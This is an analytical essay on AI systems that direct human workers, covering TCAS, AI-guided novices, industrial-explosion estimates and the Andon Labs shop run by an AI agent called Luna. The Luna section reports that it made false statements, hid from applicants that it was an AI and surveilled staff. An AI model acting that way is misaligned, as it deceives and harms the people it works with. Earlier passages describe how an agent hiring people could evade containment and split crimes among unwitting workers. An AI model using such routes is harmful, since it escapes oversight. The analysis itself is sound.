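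When two aircraft both receive commands, their pilots have a further reason to obey, because the commands are coordinated. The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS, and this was dangerous only because the Tupolev's crew did not. But coordination cannot be the only reason to obey, because often only one aircraft receives a command. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study of a year of radar data for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that this was the case in 84% of encounters.

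Commands are also rare. The Eurocontrol data contained 1,256 initial commands in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot therefore spends very little of her working life under the system's direction, and airlines can train her for those few seconds. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, and BFU urged Russia to include such practice, or interactive computer training, in its own programme.

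Pilots accept the rule more readily than they follow it. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that pilots in the Eurocontrol study followed only 38% of commands correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. The 38% is somewhat harsh, because even a pilot who matched ICAO's standard model would narrowly fail a check at eight seconds. The model allows five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Drozdowski and Michalski reported in *What's Going On Up There?* that compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but that pilots were still not flying almost a third of commands correctly.

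An AI supervisor has few of the features that justify TCAS. It gives instructions all day for several purposes, some of which the worker may not share. Its owner can change its targets overnight without asking anybody. In the shortened visit, the software also had less information than the care worker about the fact that mattered most. TCAS is a better precedent for a much narrower system, such as an alarm that forbids a care worker to give a medicine because a colleague gave the same dose an hour ago. The alarm has information that she can't see, and its purpose is to keep the client safe, which she also wants.

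### Does performing the act amount to control?

A firm might defend its AI supervisor by pointing out that a person performs every act, so people remain in control. The argument needs three premises:

1. When an AI supervisor directs work, a person performs every act.
2. Whoever performs an act controls it, because she could refuse.
3. If people control every act, people control the work as a whole.

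An AI supervisor performs some acts itself. It sends messages, assigns visits and, if the firm lets it, withholds shifts. When it cuts a visit to 20 minutes, it also gives the next part of the care worker's day to somebody else. The premise that a person performs every act is plausible only for physical acts such as lifting, driving and washing.

A person who performs an act controls her own movements, but not necessarily the plan they serve. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) discusses computers that take over movement, including exoskeletons that help patients walk after surgery. A patient wearing one gives up some control of her legs, but she may still have decided to walk to the window. The care worker, by contrast, controls her own legs as she leaves the client's house, but leaving after 20 minutes serves a plan that she did not make and may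 not know.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an extreme case of this separation. He imagines an AI agent that hires people online and gives each of them one piece of a crime, so that none of them knows the whole plan. A worker who delivers a parcel controls the delivery but not the fraud it completes. Krook expects her criminal liability to depend largely on what she knew, under the innocent agent principle. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* also warns that workers may become accessories to fraud without understanding what their task is for.

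The care worker could still refuse to leave, and that power is real however often workers use it. But it only lets her veto her own next act and gives her no say over the rest of the schedule. Baum and Laux make the related point that a person whose action is needed for a process to run is an "actor" within it, and that this role does not make her its overseer.

Even if each person has full control of her own part, it doesn't follow that people control the whole. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, both crews were flying their own aircraft, but nobody controlled the distance between them. Arguing that people control an AI system because people carry out each act also uses "people" in two senses, first for the workers and then for whoever runs the system.

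The argument is partly right. A fleet of robots can run without the staff's cooperation, but an AI supervisor has no effect on clients if all 200 care workers ignore it. By acting together, the workers could stop the schedule, which gives them leverage over the agency but not the power to set the schedule themselves.

### Where direction through people is safer

An AI that directs people usually takes effect more slowly than one that acts itself, which leaves more time to correct its mistakes. In a self-driving car, emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, as Baum and Laux note, so people can only adjust its settings beforehand. If a faulty update at six in the morning halves the length of every visit at the home-care agency, the instructions reach 200 phones within seconds, but the visits take all day, so an overseer who notices by eight can restore most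 of them.

People also bring knowledge of their surroundings, though its value varies. What a care worker sees in a client's bedroom is usually more useful than the machine's data, but the data was more useful than what the crew could see in the dark over Lake Constance.

An AI that directs people is harder to control than one that acts itself when people extend its reach. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed robots and automated laboratories and found that they work within limits, with no evidence that they operate reliably unattended in open settings. Hired people don't have these limits. They can drive, carry things and, in Krook's example, smell whether food has gone off. An agent can also pay for somebody's presence, identity or social influence, and Zhu and Cai warn that this bypasses the technical boundary around the agent's own software.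 The home-care agency could deny its AI supervisor access to every electronic lock, but this would achieve little if the care workers carry keys and go where it sends them.

Outsiders may not notice that an AI is directing the work. A client would recognize a robot at the door, but a client who sees a care worker leave early can't tell that software set the time, and may well blame her. On the other hand, any worker who notices a problem can complain to an inspector or a newspaper. But each of the 200 workers sees only her own visits, so a pattern of neglect may be visible only in the agency's records.

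The comparison is less one-sided for shutdown. A warehouse robot stops when an operator cuts its power, but switching off an AI supervisor leaves its last instructions on everybody's phone, and people will keep following them until somebody tells them not to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may also keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The agency is better placed to continue services with people than with robots, because its care workers know their clients and could probably manage for a few days with a paper rota, provided someone in the office still knows how to draw one up.

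Having an AI direct people therefore seems safer when the work is slow and the workers understand its purpose and are free to depart from the plan. It is most dangerous when the AI divides a job among strangers who each see only part of it. Limits on hardware and software permissions do not contain such an AI, and none of the people involved knows enough to object.

### When advice becomes an instruction

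A recommendation that a person cannot realistically decline gives an AI about as much authority as a command would, even if the vendor says its product only makes recommendations. The scale that Zhu and Cai use for an AI's delegated authority ranks recommendation lowest and direct action highest, which makes sense if the person is free to say no.

Aviation rules specify which automated messages pilots must obey. *ACAS Bulletin 19* explains that after a "traffic, traffic" warning, pilots must keep following the controller and must not manoeuvre based on the warning alone. Once TCAS issues a resolution advisory, they must follow it at once, even against the controller's instructions, according to *ACAS Bulletin 22*. Both messages are officially called advisories, so pilots can't tell from the name which one is binding.

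Where a workplace has no such rule, the answer depends on the circumstances, including what happens if the worker does nothing. An older scale of automation distinguishes a computer that acts only if a person approves from one that acts unless she objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider the difference significant, because it turns the person from a gate that an action must pass through into a switch that can only stop it. If the agency's app confirms a shorter visit unless the care worker objects within two minutes, the visit will be shortened whenever she is too busy to respond.

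Penalties, even small ones, also affect whether people follow an AI's directions. A driver who ignores the navigation may lose five minutes, while a care worker who ignores the schedule may lose a bonus or get a mark on her record. Even having to fill in a form each time she departs from a recommendation, but never when she accepts one, will push her towards accepting.

People also need time to judge what a system tells them. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to resolve a contradiction that the rule-makers had left open for years. A clinician who receives one alert an hour can examine the patient and form her own view, but with thirty an hour she will have to accept most of them without checking.

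Finally, the person needs an alternative. Baum and Laux ask whether she could, in principle, reach the same judgement independently. A radiologist can look at a mammogram without the software's marks. A surgeon who sees a tumour's boundaries only through an augmented-reality display has nothing to check the display against, and a driver in a strange city with no map has little to check directions against. A care worker can judge for herself that a client is ill, but if she can't afford to lose the job, she may still have no practical alternative to leaving on time.

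These pressures can turn what is formally only an input to a decision into the decision itself. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

How often people follow a system's output is a poor guide to whether the system advises or instructs them. Drivers may follow nearly every route because the routes are good, while pilots often fail to follow TCAS commands even though they are required to. Cases where the output was wrong are more informative. The agency could check the records of every client who was ill during a shortened visit, count how many care workers stayed longer, and find out what happened to those workers afterwards. If almost nobody stayed, or those who did lost shifts, the schedule is an instruction, even if the app calls it something else.

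## Whether expert-level direction by AI could extend to most kinds of work

The home-care agency's AI supervisor decides when a care worker arrives and leaves, but it doesn't tell her how to lift a client or dress a wound. A more capable system might watch through a camera and talk her through each step, as an experienced nurse would. If AI could do the same for electricians and laboratory technicians, it could direct a lot of work that only specialists can do today.

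The case for extending such direction to most kinds of work rests on five premises:

1. AI has expert knowledge of the field.
2. A lack of know-how, rather than a lack of hands, limits what people can produce.
3. AI can turn the know-how into instructions in time for people to use them.
4. AI can perceive enough of what is happening to correct errors.
5. People will follow the instructions, and the law allows it.

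AI could direct people even where know-how is plentiful, but the gains would be smaller. Furniture movers with perfect instructions, for example, would still carry one sofa at a time.

### How direction might raise output tenfold

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine a period when AI can do most desk work but robots are still scarce. They expect desk work to be automated first because it leaves plenty of data to learn from and avoids the complications of the physical world. People would then do the physical work under AI direction. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would use the recordings to advise each of them in real time, improve the running of whole factories and coordinate large projects. This arrangement requires no new machines, so it could in principle spread quickly, although regulation and people's ability to adapt might slow it down.

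Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate the gain:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or "about 10X"

The figure for workers is based on a study of mostly manual jobs, in which one standard deviation in performance was about 20% of the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9. Davidson and Hadshar round up to 2, partly because AI might make people better than today's best. For organisations, they estimate that a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The last doubling comes from people who move into manual work after AI takes over their desk jobs.

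*The industrial explosion*, a summary posted online, says that output could rise tenfold within a few years. It presents the work as a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also doesn't claim that the change would be good, since higher productivity might reduce people's freedom somewhat.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Output rises 2.7-fold with the low figures for workers and firms and no new manual workers, and 14-fold with the high figures and a doubled workforce. The factors also overlap, because the best firms do well partly by hiring the best workers. And some of the difference between an average bricklayer and an excellent one comes from strength and practice, which no instruction can supply. A two- or threefold gain therefore seems much easier to defend than a tenfold one.

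One objection is that the estimate may be too low. In a discussion of *the industrial explosion*, David Manheim argued that a normal distribution rules out workers who are many times better than average. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually find normally distributed output, even when they try to measure it objectively. Manheim had already pointed out that most of these measures leave little room for extreme performance.

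Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also argues for rapid growth, but on different grounds. He assumes an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and argues that it could also operate robots. From US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. People play a small part in his account. More of them might work in factories during the early investment boom, and they would do whatever work machines could not. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

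Directing people gives a one-off gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, whereas robots can build more robots. But Binder expects the economy's first doubling of output to take several years, because there would be few robots at first and few machine tools for making them. AI-directed human labour would matter most in those years, though that period might be short. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, and at that price few employers would bother to perfect their instructions to people.

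### Where know-how is scarce

AI plausibly has expert knowledge in many fields. Binder notes that AI systems have produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Knowledge of a particular workplace is harder for AI to acquire, because often nobody has written it down. A care worker may know that one client hides her tablets and that another eats only if he can sit by the window.

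Jobs differ much more in whether a lack of know-how limits output. It does in heart ultrasound, for example. In the United States, demand for ultrasound grew by 55% over a decade while training capacity grew by 23%, according to *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025). The country has about 90,000 sonographers, the specialists who take the scans. It also has more than five million family doctors and nurses who could take basic scans if they knew how, according to *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025).

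The home-care agency has the opposite problem. Its staff know how to wash and feed people but lack time. Expert instructions might help a care worker spot an infection, but they wouldn't restore the 25 minutes that a sick client lost because of the schedule.

Pay gives a rough idea of how common each situation is. Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because almost anyone could learn to be a guard. Many of the lowest-paid jobs are in cleaning, food service and personal care, which most able-bodied adults can do with little training. AI may improve how the work in these jobs is planned, but workers have less to learn from it.

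### Experiments with guided novices

The most impressive demonstration took place in a Harvard cleanroom, where researchers make microscopic devices on silicon wafers. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe APEX, a system that uses mixed-reality goggles to guide people through procedures. They first recorded experts carrying out each procedure. While a novice wears the goggles, one AI agent describes what the camera shows and another works out which step she has reached. A third compares her actions with the procedure, warns her of errors and tells her what to do next.

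Lin and colleagues compared experts with novices who had APEX and novices who had only the operating manual. One task was to etch a wafer with a reactive gas. Novices with only the manual hesitated, did steps in the wrong order and often failed to finish, while those with APEX matched experienced users within one session. Another task was to spread a liquid over a wafer to form a thin film. Novices with APEX got the thickness right at the first attempt, while those with only the manual either failed to produce a continuous film or missed the target by a wide margin.

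The manual is a weak baseline, because new users normally spend months or years learning from a mentor. The experiment shows that APEX is much better than the manual, but not that it is better than a mentor. It also covered only a few set procedures that experts had already demonstrated for the system.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested four shorter tasks: making tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applying a tourniquet. Twelve participants did each task three times, in varying order. They had a brief description of the goal, paper instructions, or an AI guide in an augmented-reality headset. The results for first attempts were:

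| Help | Success rate | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI guide | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

People succeeded more than twice as often with the AI guide as with paper instructions, although they made errors in almost as many steps. The guide may have prevented the few errors that ruin a task. But twelve people doing four tasks make at most 48 first attempts, or about 16 for each kind of help, so the percentages are very imprecise. The guide was also slow, which matters more when applying a tourniquet than when making a sandwich. But people seemed to learn from it. After one attempt with the AI, they succeeded on their own 67% of the time, compared with 50% after paper instructions.

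*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger and less encouraging trial, in which researchers randomly gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience either leading language models or ordinary internet access. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed all five. Participants given models could ask them for help, which is different from having a system watch each step, but many people who use AI for practical work today also use it by asking for help.

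AI direction has been tested most thoroughly in heart ultrasound. The user must hold a probe at the right place and angle on the patient's chest to get a useful picture, and the software shows which way to move it. Kumar and colleagues lent portable ultrasound devices to 38 doctors in training at Stanford and randomly chose half to receive AI guidance. After two weeks, the 33 who remained in the trial scanned the same volunteer. Those who had practised with AI took a median of 152 seconds to obtain five views of the heart, compared with 266 seconds for the others, and their images scored 15 points, compared with 11. Everyone took this test on a different make of device from the one they had practised on, so the trial measured what the doctors had learned more than how well they followed the software's directions.

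Trost and colleagues worked with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each, then scanned 240 patients with AI guidance. Specialists scanned the same patients without the guidance. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had made each scan, judged all the nurses' scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), the size of the right ventricle, and any significant fluid around the heart. For the large vein that enters the heart from below, the nurses' scans were good enough to judge its size in 78% of patients, compared with 98% for the specialists. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

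Two other studies found no benefit for novices. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition*, novices took a median of 85 seconds to obtain a view of the abdomen with AI and 53 seconds without it, with no significant difference in quality. AI also slowed experienced users. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026), 14 novices and 10 experienced trainees scanned the heart, and the AI's guidance improved only the experienced group's images.

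These results are compatible if people need time to learn how to follow instructions. Both disappointing studies measured the immediate effect of AI assistance, while Stanford's doctors had two weeks with their devices and Trost's nurses had a training course and practice patients. For a novice who is still learning to hold the probe, the arrows may be one more thing to attend to.

Even the successful studies give employers limited evidence. Most studies of AI-guided ultrasound ask experts whether the images are adequate, according to the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. Another review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, notes that an image can be adequate without leading to a correct diagnosis or a healthier patient. The nurses in these studies took the images, but cardiologists still had to interpret them.

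### What the AI can perceive

Ultrasound suits AI guidance unusually well because the software receives the same picture an expert would use to judge the scan. In the study by Trost and colleagues, the software automatically saved a clip when it rated the picture good enough, and the cardiologists agreed in 99.7% of cases. Only 40.5% of the clips that nurses had to save manually were good enough. The software therefore detected fairly reliably when its guidance had worked, and a nurse could tell that she might need help if no clip was saved automatically.

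In the cleanroom, APEX had to rely on a camera. Lin and colleagues staged four errors in the etching process, such as opening the chamber too early or setting the power to 100 watts instead of 50, and APEX recognised and corrected them with an average accuracy of 96%. They chose these errors because each can ruin a wafer, but the test doesn't show whether APEX would catch an error that nobody had thought of. The camera also captures only what the wearer looks at, so she has to keep checking the machines, and sending the images to a remote model causes a delay. Lin and colleagues suggest connecting the cleanroom machines directly to the system, but this solution wouldn't help in a client's bedroom.

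An AI that watches work through a camera can't feel what the worker touches. Some of the 12 scientists in Hou, Cheng and colleagues' *Beyond the Desk* (2026) make tiny fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments, which takes fine handling that people learn by feel and struggle to put into words. A care worker may likewise notice that a client's skin is clammy or that he leans on her more heavily than yesterday. She could report this to an AI supervisor, but only if she already knew it mattered, in which case she would need less direction.

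Some workplaces don't allow the equipment. One of the fusion laboratories bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks because of contamination. A neuroscientist keeps wireless devices out of the experiment room because their signals can interfere with his recordings, and a researcher who studies primates avoids bright screens that might distract the animals. Better models won't remove these obstacles, though special equipment might remove some.

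Rare emergencies are hard for a different reason. If something unexpected and serious happens in one home-care visit in a thousand, a system could handle 99.9% of visits well and still fail in every emergency. The agency makes 2,000 visits a day, so it would face two emergencies a day. None of the ultrasound or cleanroom experiments tested what happens when a patient collapses or a machine breaks in an unfamiliar way.

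### Managing a whole project

The largest factor in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate comes from better-run organisations, which need good plans as well as good step-by-step instructions. The Manager Agent that Masters and colleagues proposed in October 2025 is a direct attempt to automate this work. Its task graph, which shows which tasks depend on others, changes as work proceeds. For example, if a report fails a check, the agent can stop the tasks that depend on it, add a correction task and assign it to somebody else.

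Masters and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observable stochastic game. This is a mathematical model in which several players act at the same time, chance affects the results, and each player sees only part of what is going on. The state of a project at any moment is

s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

G is the task graph, W the available workers, C the messages between them, X the documents and other things they have produced, and U the stakeholder's priorities. Each player i chooses an action and receives a reward Rᵢ. P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that the project moves from state s to state s′ and the players observe o, given their combined actions a.

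Because each player has a separate reward, the model can represent a worker who cares more about finishing her own task than about the project. In one solution that Masters and colleagues consider, no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and no other arrangement would make one player better off without making another worse off. This standard is hard to meet, and the stakeholder can also change U halfway through.

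They tested agents on 20 simulated projects, including a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a product recall. The workers were AI agents and simulated people, some of whom joined or left partway through. GPT-5 managed each project in three ways, five times each, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Method | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each type of action at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |
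| Reason about each action | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assign every task at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The agent achieved more when it assigned all the work at the start and then left the simulated people alone, but it also broke more constraints. When it reasoned about each action, projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because other tasks had to wait for the simulated people to finish theirs.

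GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models are much more capable, so these scores probably understate what an AI manager can do today. GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 14.5 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and achieved more of the goals, but it was little better at respecting constraints or dealing with the stakeholder, which suggests that progress in those two areas may come later. Tests with simulated workers also can't show whether real people would cooperate. Real businesses, such as the San Francisco shop whose AI agent hired two full-time employees, can provide better evidence.

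### Who benefits from instructions

Autor agrees that AI could let more people do work that now belongs to highly paid experts, but only if they already have some relevant training. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house by following an online video, though he has never handled electrical pliers. If his fuse box differed from the one in the video, as it eventually would in some respect, a trained electrician could adapt, but he would risk a shock or a fire. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance, but an untrained person would be in trouble as soon as something went wrong.

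Most of the evidence above fits this view. The people who learned ultrasound were already nurses and doctors, who know how to treat a patient and when to call for help. Lenning and colleagues found that AI helped only the experienced group. APEX is the main exception, since its novices did well without months of training. But a mistake in the cleanroom ruins a wafer instead of injuring someone, and the experiment didn't require the novices to improvise. An AI guide can also do more than Autor's video, because it can see that the fuse box is different from the one in the video. How much initial training people need will therefore depend on how well AI handles the unexpected, which experiments have hardly begun to measure.

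Autor also cites a study of desk work in which an AI tool that suggested replies to customers raised service agents' productivity by about 14%. New agents reached in three months a level that usually took ten. The agents could still reject a suggestion, so the study concerns assistance rather than command. The suggestions also appeared in the chat window where the agents worked, which made them much easier to deliver in time than instructions on a building site would be.

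Successful direction by AI could reduce the value of workers' own expertise. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In the scenario Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI would instead supply the thinking, and workers would become more interchangeable. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this might make wages more equal, and that wages for physical work might even rise at first. But an employer who can turn anyone into a competent technician within an hour has little reason to pay for experience. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms and developers have poor incentives to build pro-worker technology, so whether AI direction builds on workers' expertise or replaces it may depend on policy as much as on what the technology can do.

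### Trust and licences

People also have to accept the AI's instructions. The 12 scientists whom Hou and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted passive help, such as AI that would keep track of experiments, organise a laboratory's knowledge, watch for fatigue, scout field sites or carry heavy things, while they did the science themselves. One neuroscientist spends months training each rat before an operation that can last eight hours or more. A wrong answer from AI during the operation could kill the rat and waste that work, so he does not think saving a few minutes is worth the risk.

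The same scientists were happy to take AI's advice outside their specialities. The primate researcher asked ChatGPT which blade to use on acrylic glass, and a psychologist used it to fix a computer before her participants arrived. People may accept instructions most readily where they know least, which is also where they are least able to notice a mistake. However, the sample was only twelve scientists, most of them early in their careers, and they can decide for themselves whether to use AI, while a warehouse worker whose employer requires a headset has much less choice.

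People who are willing to follow AI may still follow it at the wrong times. Autor describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. Their diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode the AI when it was confident and often gave up better judgements of their own when it was uncertain. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use such tools.

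Licensing limits who may do the work, however good the instructions are. Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines in the United States. Nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s because there were too few family doctors. They had to set up training and certification, and change the rules on who may practise medicine, despite opposition from the doctors' main lobby. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. The law can change to let more people do expert work, but in this case it took decades and the nurses still needed an extra degree. Letting people without such training prescribe medicines on an AI's instructions would be a much bigger step.

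### Six occupations and the meaning of "most"

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on what each job involves. They assume current AI and ordinary equipment.

| Occupation | AI has the knowledge | Know-how limits output | Instructions arrive in time | AI perceives enough | People follow and law allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | Strong | Partial: mainly for new staff | Strong | Strong: the work is on screen | Strong |
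| Warehouse picker | Strong | Weak: walking and lifting take the time | Strong | Strong for items and locations | Strong, if the pace is safe |
| Cleanroom technician | Strong once experts have shown it the procedures | Strong | Strong for set procedures | Partial | Partial: some sites ban devices |
| Nurse who takes heart scans | Strong | Strong | Partial: studies disagree | Strong for most views | Partial: a doctor still interprets the scan |
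| Electrician | Strong in general, partial for old buildings | Strong | Partial | Weak behind walls | Weak for people without training |
| Home-care worker | Partial: it doesn't know each client's habits | Weak: time is short | Partial | Weak for touch, smell and mood | Partial: clients may object |

No occupation has a clear "strong" in every column. The warehouse picker comes close, but better know-how would raise her output the least. The nurse's scans are only a small part of her job. Better sensors and models could improve several of the ratings, but they would not give a care worker more time with each client.

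The claim that AI could direct people in "most domains" is most plausible if "domains" means tasks. Jobs contain many routine tasks, such as labelling a sample or checking a switch, for which AI already has the knowledge and a camera gives it enough information. An AI that can direct only those tasks could still be useful in nearly every occupation.

Expert-level direction by AI is much less plausible for whole jobs than for single tasks, because one difficult task can be enough to require a trained person. Suppose AI can direct nine tasks out of ten, and the difficult ones are spread at random. A job of ten tasks would then have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no difficult ones. In practice, difficult tasks tend to cluster in the same jobs, which raises that chance, but an electrician who can deal with an unfamiliar fuse box will still have to be there when someone opens it.

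Decisions are the hardest to count. The agency's software sets the time, length and order of 2,000 visits a day, and those choices could easily be most of the decisions anyone records. During each visit, the care worker also decides how to hold the client, whether to repeat a question and whether the client looks worse than yesterday. Nobody records those decisions, so the agency could report that AI makes nearly all its decisions even though its clients' safety still depends on what care workers decide.

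## Managerial authority held by an AI

An AI, like a person, has managerial authority if it can give workers instructions that their organisation expects them to follow. The home-care agency's software can direct 200 people only because the agency expects them to follow the software's schedule.

Authority is different from competence. The agency's most experienced care worker may know best how long a visit should last, but a colleague who ignores her advice breaks no rule. An overseer in her first week can change that colleague's whole day, even if she does it badly. A manager needn't be the employer. When a hospital takes on a nurse from a staffing agency, the ward manager tells the nurse what to do, although the staffing agency employs and pays her.

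An AI can manage people, even badly and without being their employer, as long as an organisation tells its staff to follow the AI's instructions. It may hold only some of a manager's powers, just as many human shift managers set the rota and give orders but need a director's approval to hire or dismiss anyone.

### A shop with an AI manager

In 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. The lab signed a three-year lease in the city's Cow Hollow district. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, it then gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. When the shop, Andon Market, opened in April, Luna used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 (SFist, 2026). The lab's founders said they didn't expect the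 business to make much money. Their earlier agents had run vending machines, and the lab's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had found that such agents were not yet ready to run businesses.

Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the company card. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale.

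Luna also hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment website, and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. That seems reasonable, but Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the job listing would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The applicants who would have been deterred were the ones who most needed to know, since some of them would presumably have turned down a job under an AI manager.

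Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. When it launched the shop, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and Fortune reports that it added "For now." At the company's café, an AI agent advertised for a barista, screened and interviewed the applicants, and made the offers by itself.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name about two weeks after the shop opened, says that Luna could change schedules without approval and could "technically" dismiss staff, but referred some problems to "the Board", meaning the people above it. On paper, Luna had most of the powers of an ordinary shop manager, and more than some managers have.

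### Rotas, cameras and a shop that couldn't sell

Luna had trouble with the rota from the start. SFist reported that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but had not scheduled any staff. The Next Web puts the failure a day later, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee asking if anyone could come in. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder, Luna later approved shifts on seven days in a row, which may have broken California's labour law. If so, Andon Labs would have been liable, because it is the employer.

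Luna told people some things that were false. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements about signing leases and ordering products, as well as surveillance of employees. The OECD's software generates these entries from news reports, so they are weak evidence for the details, but the monitoring is clear from Luna's own messages. One afternoon an employee working alone in the shop wrote that they were going out and would be back soon. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the reply, which began "STOP, please do not leave" and told the employee to turn round if they had already left. Luna then reported to the Board that the front-door camera showed an empty shop with the door open.

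A human manager might well have sent the same message, and perhaps looked at the same camera, but could also have walked over and minded the shop. Luna depends on the staff for everything physical, so once an employee has left, it can only send messages and keep a record.

The shop also had no plan for when Luna was unavailable. In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy mugs there while Luna was offline. According to The Next Web, the employee wasn't authorised to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could have taken the money in the shop, but only Luna had the authority to approve the sale. Giving staff standing permission to sell things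 would be a simple fix.

Staff disagreed about their manager. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Both reactions are possible in the same shop because a manager can monitor people closely and still do little about what it finds.

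### The dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook after being asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under the handbook's rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning to reduced hours or dismissal. According to TechFeed, Luna wrote these rules six days before it hired the employee it later recommended dismissing.

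That employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV reproduces, gives the reason as "repeated lateness", though some reports say the employee missed those shifts. One Sunday, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Luna had lost track of its handbook and excused each incident. One morning, the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the shop would open when they got there. They clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. TechFeed also mentions other problems, including snacks bought on the company card and ignored instructions.

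Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning about punctuality and accurate timekeeping. It argued that dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the lab saw a reason Luna had underweighted.

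The lab replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record, concluded that these had brought no improvement, and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had advised that somebody dismiss the employee in a conversation, which in practice meant that a human would do it.

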